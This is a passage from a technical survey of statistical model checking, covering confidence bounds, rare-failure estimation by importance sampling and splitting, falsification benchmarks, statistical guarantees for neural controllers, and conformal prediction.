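Suppose a run produces the value 1,000 with probability one in 1,000 and otherwise zero, so the average is 1. In 500 runs, there is a 61% chance that every value is zero, and the normal interval then contains only zero. Budde and colleagues tested an example with these numbers and found that the nominal 95% interval contained the true average only about 39% of the time. Without a known limit on the value, no method can be sound, because the sample could always miss an even rarer and larger one.

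If every cost lies between known limits a and b, Hoeffding's inequality extends Okamoto's bound to the average cost by multiplying the error tolerance by b − a. With costs from 0 to 100, 18,445 runs give the average to within 1 at 95% confidence.

Budde and colleagues recommend the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz (DKW) inequality for bounding an average when the number of runs, k, is fixed. With confidence 1 − δ, the true share of runs with a value of at most x differs from the observed share by no more than √(ln(2/δ)/(2k)), for all x at once. With 18,445 runs and 95% confidence, this margin is one percentage point. The method therefore computes the lower bound on the average by replacing the highest 1% of observed values with the minimum possible value, and the upper bound by replacing the lowest 1% with the maximum possible value. If values can range from 0 to 100 and every observed value is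 10, the DKW interval for the average is 9.9 to 10.9, while Hoeffding's inequality gives 9 to 11.

The DKW interval always lies inside Hoeffding's and can be half as wide. On 44 standard benchmark problems, Hoeffding's interval was typically 1.72 times as wide as the DKW interval. *Statistical Model Checking Beyond Means* (2025) extends the approach to quantiles, such as the cost that 95% of runs stay below, and to the average cost of the worst few percent of runs. For a safety-related cost, these can be more informative than the overall average.

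Budde and colleagues also measured coverage, meaning how often the intervals contained the true value, on the 44 problems, using 5,000 repetitions at a nominal 95% confidence. With 1,000 runs each, the normal interval's coverage was clearly below 95% on 10 problems, and the lowest was 90.8%. When sampling stopped once the interval was narrow, coverage was clearly below 95% on 16 problems, and the lowest was 72.3%.

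The two sound methods were right at least 99.9% of the time, so their intervals were wider than necessary. This caution can make a method slow. When the user specified the width, Hoeffding's inequality required so many runs that 39 of the 44 problems exceeded the 10-minute limit.

Finding the upper limit b is easy if a run has a fixed number of steps and each step has a maximum cost. It is much harder if runs continue until they reach a goal, because a few may take extremely long. Budde and colleagues prove that a finite model still allows a sound estimate, given limits on its number of states, its smallest transition probability and its largest cost per state. But for a model with only five states, the required run length exceeds 100 million steps.

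Their practical method gives only a lower bound. It sets the largest observed costs to zero, as in the DKW calculation, and the bound approaches the true average as the number of runs grows. On the benchmarks, ten times as many runs typically reduced the gap by a factor of 2.6. A lower bound is useful for a quantity that should be large, such as distance travelled between faults, but it cannot show that an average cost is acceptably low.

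### Requirements without a time limit, and runs cut short

A run can show whether a requirement holds only if it is long enough. Zuliani and colleagues calculate the necessary length by adding the time limits of nested operators. The fuel requirement needs a run of 101 s, and the earlier stabilisation requirement, F_[0,600] G_[0,300] (|x| < 1), needs one of 900 time units.

If a property has no time limit, there may be no fixed run length that is enough to check it. Kueffner and colleagues use the example of tossing a coin until it shows heads. The probability of eventually getting heads is 1 if heads has any chance of appearing on a toss, and 0 otherwise. No finite series of tails can distinguish the two cases. A tool therefore needs extra information, such as which transitions are possible or a lower limit on the probability of any transition. Hérault and colleagues note that even then,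 the required run length can grow exponentially with the number of states.

A run can also stop early if the tool detects that the outcome can no longer change. In a finite model, this happens when the run enters a group of states that it cannot leave and that does not contain the goal. Finding such a group generally means storing the states visited, which gives up SMC's small memory use. In most benchmark models each group is a single state, so the check is easy. A continuous system may never return to exactly the same state, so the tool would need a proof, such as a barrier certificate, that the system cannot leave some region.

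Recordings from systems in service raise a similar problem, because their number is fixed and the user cannot choose the error rates in advance. The method in Younes's *Probabilistic Verification for “Black-Box” Systems* (2005), which builds on work by Sen, Viswanathan and Agha, instead reports a p-value. This is the largest probability of seeing results at least this favourable to the chosen answer if that answer is wrong.

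In one of his examples, the claim is that a system reaches a certain state within 100 time units with probability at least 90%, but the true probability is 63%. If 63 of 100 complete recordings succeed, the method correctly rejects the claim, with a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹³. If every recording instead stops before time 50, on average 39 will show success and 61 will be undecided.

Discarding the undecided recordings leaves 39 successes out of 39, which appears to confirm the false claim with a p-value of 0.016. Younes instead considers every possible outcome for the missing parts of the recordings. The observed success rate could then be anywhere from 39% to 100%, which gives no useful support for either accepting or rejecting the claim. Road tests could have the same bias if engineers left out every drive in which the safety driver took over.

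## Finding and measuring rare failures

Statistical model checking works well on large models, but the number of runs it needs grows quickly as failures become rarer. If a system fails with a small probability p, the estimate from n independent runs has a standard deviation of about √(p/n). Dividing by p gives the relative error, 1/√(pn). For p = 10⁻⁶, a relative error of 10% takes 10⁸ runs, of which about 100 fail. At one second per run, a single computer would need more than three years.

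### One failure in a billion flight hours

US aviation rules require any failure that could destroy an airliner to be "extremely improbable". The Federal Aviation Administration's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as a probability on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less. By the zero-failure formula, supporting that figure at 99% confidence takes about 4.6 billion one-hour runs without such a failure, or about 525,000 years of flying.

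Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, made the classic argument against testing for such reliability in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system that fails with probability 10⁻⁹ on a ten-hour flight runs for an average of 10¹⁰ hours, or 1.1 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

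Engineers normally fix each fault they find, but reaching the target this way can still take impractically long. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first fix to 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the target after 23 fixes, but finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

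Redundancy doesn't remove the difficulty of measuring rare failures. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, the system follows the majority, and each version fails once in 10⁵ hours. If the versions fail independently, a given pair fails together about once in 10¹⁰ hours. If shared mistakes cause joint failures once in 10⁷ hours, the system is far less reliable, yet a 100-year test has a 92% chance of showing no joint failure. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson with 27 versions and a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence predicts. Neural networks trained on similar data could also share mistakes.

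Simulation can run faster than real time. Simulating 4.6 billion hours would take about 190 days on 10,000 computers, each running 100 times faster than real time. However, the result would apply to the simulator, and a hazard missing from the simulator could easily occur more than once in a billion hours.

The FAA guidance does not depend on such tests. Under it, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, and a calculated probability is generally not enough evidence by itself. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, manufacturers may use development assurance, a systematic process for catching errors in the requirements, design and implementation.

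### Searching for a violation

Finding one failure can take far fewer simulations than measuring how often failures occur. Falsification is a directed search for a run that violates the requirement. It uses the robustness value, which is negative on a violating run, as a guide:

1. Describe the starting state and the inputs with a fixed list of numbers. For a 100 s drive, throttle and brake settings that change every 5 s take 40 numbers.
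2. Simulate the run and calculate its robustness value.
3. Use an optimisation algorithm to choose new numbers that are likely to give a lower value.
4. Stop when the value is negative or the simulation budget runs out.

Suppose a car's speed must stay below 120 for 20 s. The robustness value is then 120 minus the highest speed during those 20 s. A run that peaks at 90 has a value of 30, and one that peaks at 105 has a value of 15. Both runs pass, but the second is closer to a violation, so the search continues from that run.

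The search can still get stuck at a point where every small change raises the value, even though the violations are elsewhere. It can also go wrong when signals have different units, since engine speeds in the thousands can hide progress on road speed.

### Falsification results from 2026

*ARCH-COMP 2026 Category Report* (Khandait, Arcaini and colleagues, 2026) compares eight falsification tools against uniformly random inputs. The rules allow ten attempts at each requirement, with up to 1,500 simulations per attempt. The table shows how many attempts found a violation when the input signal format was fixed, with the average number of simulations per successful attempt in brackets.

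| Requirement | Random | ForeSee | GLLMPro | Ψ-TaLiRo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car: speed below 120 for 20 s | 0 | 8 (473) | 10 (1) | 5 (1,132) |
| Car: speed below 50 for 8 s if engine speed stays below 3,000 | 10 (472) | 10 (252) | 9 (317) | 6 (782) |
| Neural controller: magnet settles within about 4% of its target | 4 (358) | 5 (809) | 10 (170) | 0 |
| Pacemaker: 8 to 15 pulses in 10 s | 6 (576) | 0 | 10 (5) | 10 (201) |

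ForeSee works on one part of the requirement at a time, which avoids comparing quantities with different units. Ψ-TaLiRo chooses each new input using a statistical model fitted to the results so far, but it had to split 1,500 simulations among all the requirements for the same simulated system. GLLMPro uses the language model GPT-5 to propose inputs based on the requirement and earlier robustness values.

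In all ten attempts, GLLMPro's first simulation violated the first requirement. Full throttle without braking is an obvious input to try, but random inputs seldom hold the throttle near its limit for long. The benchmarks are public and the prompts kept the original signal names, so GPT-5 may also have drawn on some answers in its training data.

Khandait and colleagues do not name a best tool. On the pacemaker, ForeSee did worse than random inputs. For the magnet, small changes in the requirement greatly affected the results. When the tools could choose the format of the input signal, random inputs violated the version with a 3% tolerance in every attempt, after 39 simulations on average. They never violated the 4% version, which ForeSee violated in nine attempts out of ten.

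A search that finds no violations does not prove that none exist. In one benchmark, five cars follow one another, and the gap between the last two must regularly reach a minimum and stay at or above it for 5 s. All 15,000 random simulations met this requirement. CRLFal, which uses reinforcement learning to choose the inputs, found violations in eight attempts out of ten, after 44 simulations on average. No tool found a violation for a steam condenser with a neural controller, so either the controller meets its requirement or every search missed the violations.

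Random inputs support a statistical claim because they are independent draws from a known distribution. The 15,000 simulations without a violation show with 99% confidence that at most 0.031% of inputs from that distribution cause one. The zero-failure formula does not apply to a directed search, because it chooses each input based on earlier results and the inputs are therefore not independent.

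Part-X, a version of Ψ-TaLiRo, estimates what share of all inputs cause violations. For another requirement on the five cars, it gave a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0, although it had found violations in all ten attempts. Random inputs in the same format had produced six violations in about 8,400 simulations, or one in 1,400, so the interval was wrong.

### Importance sampling

To measure a small probability, importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for the change. Suppose that f is the true probability density of a run ω, and that the simulator draws runs from a different density g. Each failing run then counts as

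L(ω) = f(ω)/g(ω)

failures instead of one. The estimate from N runs is

p̂ = (1/N) Σᵢ L(ωᵢ) z(ωᵢ),

where z is 1 if the run fails and 0 if it passes. If g makes a particular failure 1,000 times as likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. Over many repetitions, the estimates average out to the true probability, as long as g can produce every failure that f can.

Suppose a car leaves its lane when a gust from the left exceeds 4.75 standard deviations of a Gaussian distribution, which happens with probability 1.02 × 10⁻⁶. If the simulator draws gusts from a Gaussian centred at 4.75 instead of 0, half of the runs fail. To correct for this shift, the estimate gives a gust of strength x the weight e^(11.28 − 4.75x), which is 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ at x = 4.75 and smaller for stronger gusts. Estimating the failure probability with a relative error of 10% then takes about 540 runs instead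 of 10⁸.

Most simulations have many random inputs. If these are independent, the weight of a run is the product of the ratios for each input, so small errors in choosing the sampling distributions can compound into very uneven weights.

### Choosing the distribution by cross-entropy

The ideal density is the true one restricted to failing runs, f*(ω) = z(ω)f(ω)/p. Every run drawn from it would fail and have weight p, so a single run would give p exactly. But writing down f* requires already knowing p.

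The cross-entropy method looks for the best approximation to f* within a family of densities g_λ, where λ stands for one or more adjustable parameters. Jégourel, Legay and Sedwards (2012), in *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking*, apply it as follows:

1. Start with parameters that produce at least a few failures.
2. Simulate a batch of runs and calculate the weight of each failing run.
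3. Choose the λ that maximises Σᵢ L(ωᵢ) z(ωᵢ) log g_λ(ωᵢ). This makes the failing runs as likely as possible, with more importance given to those with larger weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the parameters settle, then estimate p from a new batch.

In the gust example, the only parameter is the centre of the Gaussian. Step 3 moves it to the weighted average of the failing gusts, and it settles at about 4.94.

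Jégourel and colleagues study models in which different types of random event, such as component failures, occur at different rates. They use one parameter per type of event, which is far fewer than one per transition. They prove that the best parameters are essentially unique, but they do not prove that their procedure always finds them.

### Splitting runs at intermediate levels

Importance splitting keeps the original probabilities and makes copies of runs that come close to failing. *Distributed Verification of Rare Properties using Importance Splitting Observers* (2015) illustrates the idea with neutrons entering a shield. Very few pass all the way through, but many of those that reach one layer go on to reach the next. If a run must pass through levels 1 to m before it fails, then

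p = P(reach level 1) × P(reach level 2 | reached level 1) × … × P(fail | reached level m − 1),

where the vertical bar means "given that".

Suppose a lead car brakes and accelerates at random, and the car behind fails if its margin over the safe distance falls to zero. The first stage simulates 1,000 runs and saves a run's state when its margin first falls to 20 m. The second stage starts 1,000 new runs from randomly chosen saved states, with fresh random behaviour by the lead car, and saves the states of those that reach 14 m. Later stages repeat this with smaller margins.

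| Margin to reach | 20 m | 14 m | 9 m | 5 m | 2 m | 0 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach it, out of 1,000 | 112 | 95 | 103 | 88 | 107 | 98 |

The estimate is 0.112 × 0.095 × 0.103 × 0.088 × 0.107 × 0.098, or 1.01 × 10⁻⁶. It took 6,000 runs, most of them shorter than a full drive. If the stages were independent, the relative error would be about 23%. Plain sampling would need 18 million runs to match that. The actual error is larger, because runs that start from the same saved state resemble each other.

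*A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) calls this version Fixed Effort. In another version, RESTART, a run splits as soon as it reaches a higher level, and the copies merge again if they fall back.

*Model Checking as Control* (2015) recommends levels with nearly equal probabilities, because these minimise the variance of the product. If only one run in 10,000 got from one level to the next, a stage of 1,000 runs would have a 90% chance of producing none that did, in which case the estimate would be zero.

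The quantity that defines the levels must also reflect how likely failure is. A car with a 20 m margin that is closing at 10 m/s may be more likely to fail than one with a 15 m margin that is keeping pace. *Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2025) shows that earlier automatic methods for choosing this quantity are ineffective when failure depends on unlikely timing, and derives a quantity that includes the model's timer values.

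Splitting also needs randomness during the run. In the cruise control benchmark, only the starting state varies, so all copies of a run would be identical.

### Failures that the estimate misses

In the gust example, suppose the car also leaves its lane when a gust from the right exceeds 4.5 standard deviations. Such a gust has a probability of 3.40 × 10⁻⁶, which raises the total failure probability to 4.42 × 10⁻⁶. A simulator that draws gusts centred at 4.75 from the left would produce a gust this strong from the right about once in 10²⁰ runs. After 10,000 runs, the estimate would be about 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ with an estimated relative error of 2.3%, although the true probability is more than four times as high.

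The estimate is still correct on average, because a failing gust from the right would have a weight of more than 10¹⁴, but in practice no such gust will be sampled. The cross-entropy method would not correct the mistake, since it learns only from failures in its own samples. Jégourel and colleagues warn that a distribution that makes failures common but produces only some kinds of failure can cause gross errors and overconfidence.

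More runs help only if there are enough of them to reach the missing failures. Choi and Glynn (2025) prove in *Logarithmic Accuracy in Importance Sampling via Large Deviations* that, for a large class of problems, the estimate approaches the probability of only part of the failure set when the number of runs is below a certain threshold. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the mismatch between g and f*.

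A common way to test whether the estimate has converged is to check that its estimated variance is small. *The sample size required in importance sampling* (2015) proves that this test will probably report convergence by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance. A difficult problem may need far more runs than that, so relying on the test can end sampling much too early.

Splitting can miss failures in the same way. Suppose a sensor fault in the first second causes a collision with probability 4 × 10⁻⁶, in addition to the gradual failures in the table. A first stage of 1,000 runs has only a 0.4% chance of including the fault. Ten repetitions would probably all give estimates near 10⁻⁶, so the result would look reliable even though the true probability is about 5 × 10⁻⁶. *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020) also warns that splitting methods can underestimate a probability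 without any sign of a problem.

Sampling gusts from a mixture of two Gaussians, one on each side, would solve the problem, but the engineer has to know that both sides are dangerous. A million plain runs would have a 97% chance of revealing a failure caused by a gust from the right. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁹, a similar check would take billions of runs.

Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems*, instead estimate an upper bound on the failure probability. They train a neural network to enclose the whole failure set, then sample from a mixture distribution that covers the most likely parts of the enclosure. The enclosure is certain to include every failure only if a failing run still fails when any of its inputs is increased. The two-sided gusts break this condition because gusts from the right have negative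 values, so weakening a strong one increases the input but removes the failure.

### Reusing driving simulations in new scenarios

Importance sampling can also adapt existing simulations to new conditions. In *Scenario-Based Compositional Statistical Model Checking for Safety Specifications*, Pomalapally, Raeesi and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate how a driving policy performs on a long route from separate simulations of the route's parts. They tested the MetaDrive driving simulator's neural expert policy. They described the scenarios in the language Scenic and built the method into VerifAI, a toolkit for analysing AI-based systems.

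The four primitive scenarios were a straight road, an intersection, a roundabout and a curve. Combining them gave seven longer scenarios, such as a straight road followed by an intersection. For each primitive scenario, the researchers recorded 1,000 runs, called traces, and reused them in every combination.

A car entering the intersection from the straight road may have a different speed or heading from the cars in the separate intersection runs. The method therefore weights each intersection run by the density of its starting state among cars leaving the straight road, divided by the density of that state among the recorded intersection starts. It also tracks how much of the requirement the car has already met or broken, such as whether it has already nearly stopped once when the limit is one near-stop.

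The four requirements gave 28 pairs of scenario and requirement. For each pair, Pomalapally and colleagues compared the method's estimate with a direct one from 1,000 simulations of the whole route. The average difference was 0.039, and 27 of the 28 differences were at most 0.08. Eight exceeded 0.05, whereas chance alone would rarely make two direct estimates differ by more than about 0.044, so the method probably adds some systematic error.

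The largest gap between the direct and compositional estimates was 0.116 (0.310 versus 0.426). It occurred when the car drove along a straight road and then through the other three scenarios in random order, and at some point had to steer sharply for three consecutive steps. Pomalapally and colleagues attribute the gap to poor overlap between the states in which cars left one scenario and the states in which recorded runs of the next one began. If cars leave a curve faster than any recorded car entered the intersection, there are no suitable runs to reweight. Recording runs with more varied starting speeds and headings makes such gaps less likely.

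Reuse saves time when there are many scenarios. In 15 minutes, the direct method completed only 20 runs of the scenario with the random order. When both methods had the same total simulation time for each scenario, their estimates differed from their own 1,000-run results by nearly the same amount on average (0.038 and 0.039). The advantage therefore comes from using one set of recordings for all seven scenarios.

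The densities in the weights are estimated by kernel density estimation, which places a Gaussian bump on each recorded state and averages the bumps. With suitable bump widths, the estimate approaches the true density as the number of recordings goes to infinity. With 1,000 recordings, the error depends on the bump width, the number of variables and the unknown shape of the true density, and it has no general bound without assumptions about that shape.

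Dividing one estimated density by another can magnify the error. In regions where few recorded runs start, the estimated density might be half the true one, which would double the weight of those runs. Okamoto's bound and the Clopper–Pearson interval account for random variation in the number of passes and failures, but not for errors in the weights, so neither gives a guarantee for the combined estimate.

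## Statistical guarantees for neural controllers

A reachability tool has to bound every neuron's output over a whole set of states, but a simulation runs the network only once per sensor reading. A network with ten million weights takes about 20 million arithmetic operations per reading, or a billion for the 50 readings of a cruise control run. One processor core can finish that in about a second. The number of runs needed does not depend on the network. By the zero-failure formula, 459 runs without a failure are enough to conclude with 99% confidence that the failure probability is at most 1%.

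As in any SMC test, the runs must be independent draws from a stated distribution of scenarios, so a network with internal memory must have that memory reset before each run. The policy must also stay fixed during the test, because a network that keeps learning between runs has no single failure probability to estimate.

### Letting the network choose the actions

The probability of failure in a Markov decision process (MDP) depends on the policy, so without a fixed policy only its lowest and highest values over all policies can be given. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* (2020) uses a trained network as the policy. The network picks one action in every state, which leaves only random transitions. The result is a Markov chain, in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present one, so ordinary SMC applies. If the network picks an action that the model does not allow,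 the run moves to an extra state that it can never leave and counts as stalled.

*Analyzing neural network behavior through deep statistical model checking* (Gros, Hermanns and colleagues, 2022) tests this on Racetrack, a driving game on squared paper in which a car must reach the finish without hitting a wall. At each step the car can change its speed by at most one square in each direction, which gives nine possible actions. The action fails with a probability of 20%, and the car then keeps its old velocity, as on a slippery road. The networks, trained by reinforcement learning, have two hidden layers of 64 ReLUs.

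Gros and colleagues estimated the probabilities of crashing and of finishing from each square of three tracks, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence. The crash probability was mostly below 10% on the smallest track but above 50% on large parts of the other two.

The maps also showed faults that were not visible in the training curves. On one track, 90,000 training episodes gave a slightly higher average reward than 70,000, but the probability of finishing fell below 25% in an area near the start. On a ring-shaped track, a network that had always started from the starting line during training learned only one of the two routes.

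In a stress test where half of all actions failed, a conventional model checker computed the best possible results from the full MDP. The network matched them only near the finish. Elsewhere it did worse, so the slippery road alone could not explain its failures.

To test larger models, Gros and colleagues divided each square into up to 25 smaller ones, which produced almost 150 million states. The number of runs per starting square hardly grew, although each run took longer. Calling the network took 1 to 4 ms. Networks that nearly always crashed or nearly always finished needed the fewest runs, so the tool apparently adapted the number of runs to the results. Budde and colleagues showed that some rules for adapting the number of runs miss their stated confidence. The 95% confidence also applies to each square separately, so on a map with several hundred squares, dozens of estimates could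 be off by more than one percentage point.

### Sampling policies at random

Sometimes someone other than the controller makes the choices left open in the model, such as a pilot responding to a collision advisory. Lightweight strategy sampling tries many policies for these choices and represents each by a random 32-bit number, so it doesn't have to store the policies themselves. When a run reaches a state with k possible actions, the method hashes the policy's number together with the state and uses the remainder after division by k to select the action. The same number and state always give the same action, so one number represents a complete policy, however many states the model has.

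This method bounds the optimum from one side only. Suppose one sampled rule for the pilot's responses leads to a near collision in 5% of runs. The highest possible risk is then at least about 5%, but an unsampled rule might be much worse. If only one rule in a million is that bad, 10,000 samples have just a 1% chance of including such a rule. Sampling therefore cannot show that the system is safe under every policy.

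*Multi-Objective Statistical Model Checking using Lightweight Strategy Sampling* (D'Argenio, Hartmanns and colleagues, 2025) uses the method to find good trade-offs between several goals. On one model with an estimated 2.7 billion states, it took 3 to 11 s, while exact model checking had not finished after an hour. On a small treasure-hunting problem, the trade-offs were within a factor of 1.02 to 1.34 of the best possible, but on a large problem about carrying breakable bottles, they fell short by a factor of 43 to 117 at the worst point.

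Choosing the policy with the best estimate out of many also makes that policy look better than it is, because its estimate is probably partly due to luck. D'Argenio and colleagues therefore evaluate the selected policies on new runs and divide the allowed error among all the estimates.

### An early demonstration

*Statistical Verification of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems* (Zarei, Wang and Pajic, 2020) applies SMC to three closed loops with neural controllers. One of the controllers, for a robot, has two layers of 400 neurons, more than Verisig and similar tools could handle at the time. For each test, the table gives the range found for the probability of passing and the average number of runs needed to establish each end of that range at a nominal 99% confidence.

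| System | Requirement | Probability of passing | Average runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car in a valley | Reach the hilltop within 10 s | 60% to 90% | 24 and 160 |
| Two-legged robot | Walk past 2.4 on the distance scale in 5 s without falling, tilting or veering too far | 88% to 98% | 42 and 74 |
| Levitated magnet | Keep total tracking error below 1.10 over 5 s | 50% to 70% | 330 and 56 |

None of these tests took more than a minute. Zarei and colleagues write that the car meets its requirement with probability above 90%, but their published results put it below 90%. The run counts support the published results. With a 4 s limit, the test against the same 90% threshold took an average of 3.5 runs, but showing that the probability is above 90% takes at least 44 runs.

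Their algorithm simulates a batch of runs, uses the Clopper–Pearson formula to calculate the chance of a wrong answer, and stops when this chance falls below a limit α. They state that the answer is then wrong with probability at most α, for any true probability other than the threshold itself. This cannot be right, because if the threshold is 50% and the true probability is just above it, passes and failures are almost equally likely. The algorithm always stops eventually, so by symmetry it gives the wrong answer almost half the time.

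The cause is repeated checking, which also makes other stopping rules unsound. In 100 repetitions of each test, the lowest measured accuracy was 92%, against a nominal 95%, for the magnet at the 50% threshold. This fits the explanation, but 100 repetitions are too few to rule out chance. The error is much smaller when the true probability is far from the threshold, as it is in most of the tests.

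### Training until the check passes

SMC can also be part of training. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo (2026), in *Safe and Robust Neural Policy Learning with Statistical Verification for Sim-to-Real Deployment*, train a network and enlarge the region of starting states from which it is safe:

1. Using a linear approximation of the plant, compute an ellipsoid of starting states from which a linear controller provably keeps that approximation within its limits.
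2. Train a neural controller on a finite set of scenarios from this region. The training method, an evolution strategy, changes the weights at random in many directions, simulates each version, and moves the weights towards the versions that did better.
3. Check the network on new random scenarios, with an error tolerance and a failure chance δ of 1% each. It must stay within its limits and earn a minimum reward in every one.
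4. If it fails, add the failing scenarios to the training set, retrain, and start a new check from scratch.
5. If it passes, enlarge the ellipsoid along one axis and return to step 2. If no network passes for the larger region, go back to the previous one and stop expanding along that axis.

The final region had 6.14 times the volume of the original ellipsoid for a pole on a cart, which has four state variables, and 224 times the volume for a quadrotor, which has twelve. In both cases the region became about 1.57 times as wide in an average direction. The quadrotor's volume ratio is larger because the same widening increases volume more when there are more variables.

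The guarantees for the two regions also differ. The original certificate covers every starting state and unlimited time, but only for the linear approximation. The statistical check uses the nonlinear simulator, but it covers a limited time and allows up to 1% of starting states to fail. The original ellipsoid is only 0.45% of the quadrotor's enlarged region, so a network could fail from every state in the ellipsoid and still meet the 1% limit. The original regions therefore need separate checks, which found no violations.

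Curcio, Cao and Caccamo compared their networks with four controllers trained by soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. All four had converged in training and earned similar average rewards. The table shows the percentage of scenarios in which each controller broke a safety limit.

| Controller | Cart-pole, original region | Cart-pole, enlarged | Quadrotor, original region | Quadrotor, enlarged |
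|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained with SMC | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| SAC | 13.7 | 20.2 | 8.6 | 18.7 |
| SAC, Lyapunov-based reward | 2.6 | 7.2 | 5.3 | 15.0 |
| SAC, penalty for violations | 2.6 | 7.1 | 47.6 | 54.1 |
| SAC, correcting a linear controller | 5.0 | 8.4 | 14.6 | 40.7 |

A good average reward is clearly a poor guide to how often a controller fails. The comparison between training methods is less clear, because the new method used far more computation. For the quadrotor, it took 14 hours on up to 1,000 processor cores, while each SAC controller took about 10 hours on a single core.

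The hardware trials compared the linear controller with two networks that had passed the check, one of which had also been trained with random noise in its measurements and actions. The real cart started 0.10, 0.20 or 0.28 m from its target, with and without a strong fan blowing on it. The noise-trained network settled within 1.2 to 1.7 s in all six trials. The other network took 14 to 20 s in every 20 s trial, as did the linear controller in all but one. Training with noise therefore mattered more in these trials than passing the check.

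On a real quadrotor flying between waypoints, the noise-trained network had the smallest average tracking error, with and without the fan. The other network flew faster but less accurately, and the linear controller failed when the fan was on.

These trials are encouraging but provide little statistical evidence. Even if the six cart trials had been random draws, six successes would show with 99% confidence only that the failure probability is at most 54%. Both quadrotor networks from the first training stage had passed the check for the original region, but neither completed the course in the manufacturer's more detailed simulator. Curcio, Cao and Caccamo conclude that the size of the verified region indicates whether a controller is ready for use, but they compared only the first and last stages on two systems.

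### Larger robots and published controllers

The method builds on *SMC-ES* (Curcio, Mancini and Tronci, 2026), which used the same kind of loop for simulated walking robots. Its humanoid earned a verified minimum reward of 12,240, higher than the average rewards reported for ten reinforcement learning methods. The check supports the claim, with 99% confidence, that the humanoid falls or earns too little reward in at most 1% of scenarios. This is weaker than the paper's claim that it never falls, whatever its initial state. The training would have taken about 10,900 hours on a single processor.

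They also checked 25 published controllers for four walking robots, and 19 failed. A controller fails the check if it falls even once, so some of the 19 may fall in fewer than 1% of scenarios. For example, a controller that falls in 0.1% of runs has a 63% chance of failing a check of 1,000 runs.

### When a loop checks many policies

The stated confidence of 99% applies to one check of one policy that was fixed before the check began. A training loop may run many checks. Suppose training keeps producing policies that fail slightly more than 1% of the time. Each has up to a 1% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of a hundred passes is up to

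1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 63%.

The loop would stop at that policy and return it with the same certificate as a good one. Drawing new scenarios for every check does not solve the problem, because this calculation already assumes them. Curcio, Mancini and Tronci use the same δ for every check, and their proof covers only the check that the final policy passes. The later method of Curcio, Cao and Caccamo does the same, and needs more checks each time it enlarges the region.

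The actual error may be much smaller than 63%. A policy that fails 1% of the time has an almost 1% chance of passing a check of 459 runs, but Curcio, Mancini and Tronci report that a successful check takes well over 1,000 runs. The same policy would have only a 0.0043% chance of passing 1,000 runs, and the chance that at least one of a hundred such policies passes would be 0.43%. With 1,000 runs per check, the total error would stay below 1% even after about 230 checks.

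A loop can guarantee its confidence for any number of attempts by making δ smaller each time. For example, attempt k can use

δₖ = δ / (k(k + 1)).

The fractions 1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on add up to 1, so the chance that any bad policy ever passes is at most δ. D'Argenio and colleagues similarly divide their error budget among batches of policies, giving each batch a fixed fraction of what remains. If that fraction is one half, attempt k gets δ/2ᵏ. The table shows how many clean runs each rule requires for δ and an error tolerance of 1%.

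| Attempt | No correction | δ/(k(k + 1)) | δ/2ᵏ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 459 | 528 | 528 |
| 10 | 459 | 926 | 1,148 |
| 100 | 459 | 1,376 | 7,355 |

With the first rule, the hundredth attempt takes only three times as many runs as an uncorrected check. Most failed attempts take far fewer, because a check can stop at the first violation. For example, a policy that fails 10% of the time first fails on the tenth run, on average.

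An engineer can also use informal tests during training and save one formal check for the final policy. The formal check then takes only 459 runs. But if the policy fails and the engineer retrains it, the next formal check is a second attempt and the problem returns.

### Bounding the next prediction error

Many controllers rely on forecasts, such as where a pedestrian will be in a few seconds. Conformal prediction turns past forecasting errors into a bound on the next one. Lindemann, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Formal Verification and Control with Conformal Prediction*, describe the basic procedure:

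1. Take K recorded runs that played no part in training the predictor.
2. Give each run a score, such as the largest distance between the predicted and actual positions over the next 5 s.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest.
4. Choose a failure probability δ, and calculate p = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The bound C is the p-th smallest score.

The next run's score is then at most C with probability at least 1 − δ. The scores must be exchangeable, meaning that every order of the K + 1 scores is equally likely. Scores from independent runs under the same conditions are exchangeable.

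Suppose nine recorded runs have these scores in metres: 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.7, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 2.1. For δ = 0.2, p is 10 × 0.8 = 8, so C is the eighth-lowest score, 1.3 m. The score of a tenth run is equally likely to take any of the ten places in the ranking, so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest eight. A car could therefore plan its path to stay an extra 1.3 m from each predicted position.

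Nine runs are not enough for a finite 95% bound. The formula gives p = 10, which is beyond the end of the list, so C is infinite. A finite bound requires at least 19 runs for 95% and 99 runs for 99%.

The procedure makes no assumptions about the predictor, which can be a neural network of any size. A poor predictor only makes C larger, as *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (2022) observed with recurrent networks.

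A monitor can use the same calculation to warn that a run is likely to violate an STL requirement. The predictor completes the trajectory, and the monitor calculates the robustness of the result. The score is the predicted robustness minus the true robustness, so the true value is at least the prediction minus C. If C is 1.3 m and the predicted robustness is 3 m, the true value is at least 1.7 m with at least 80% probability. If the prediction is 1 m, the bound is −0.3 m and the monitor should give a warning, although the run may still meet the requirement.

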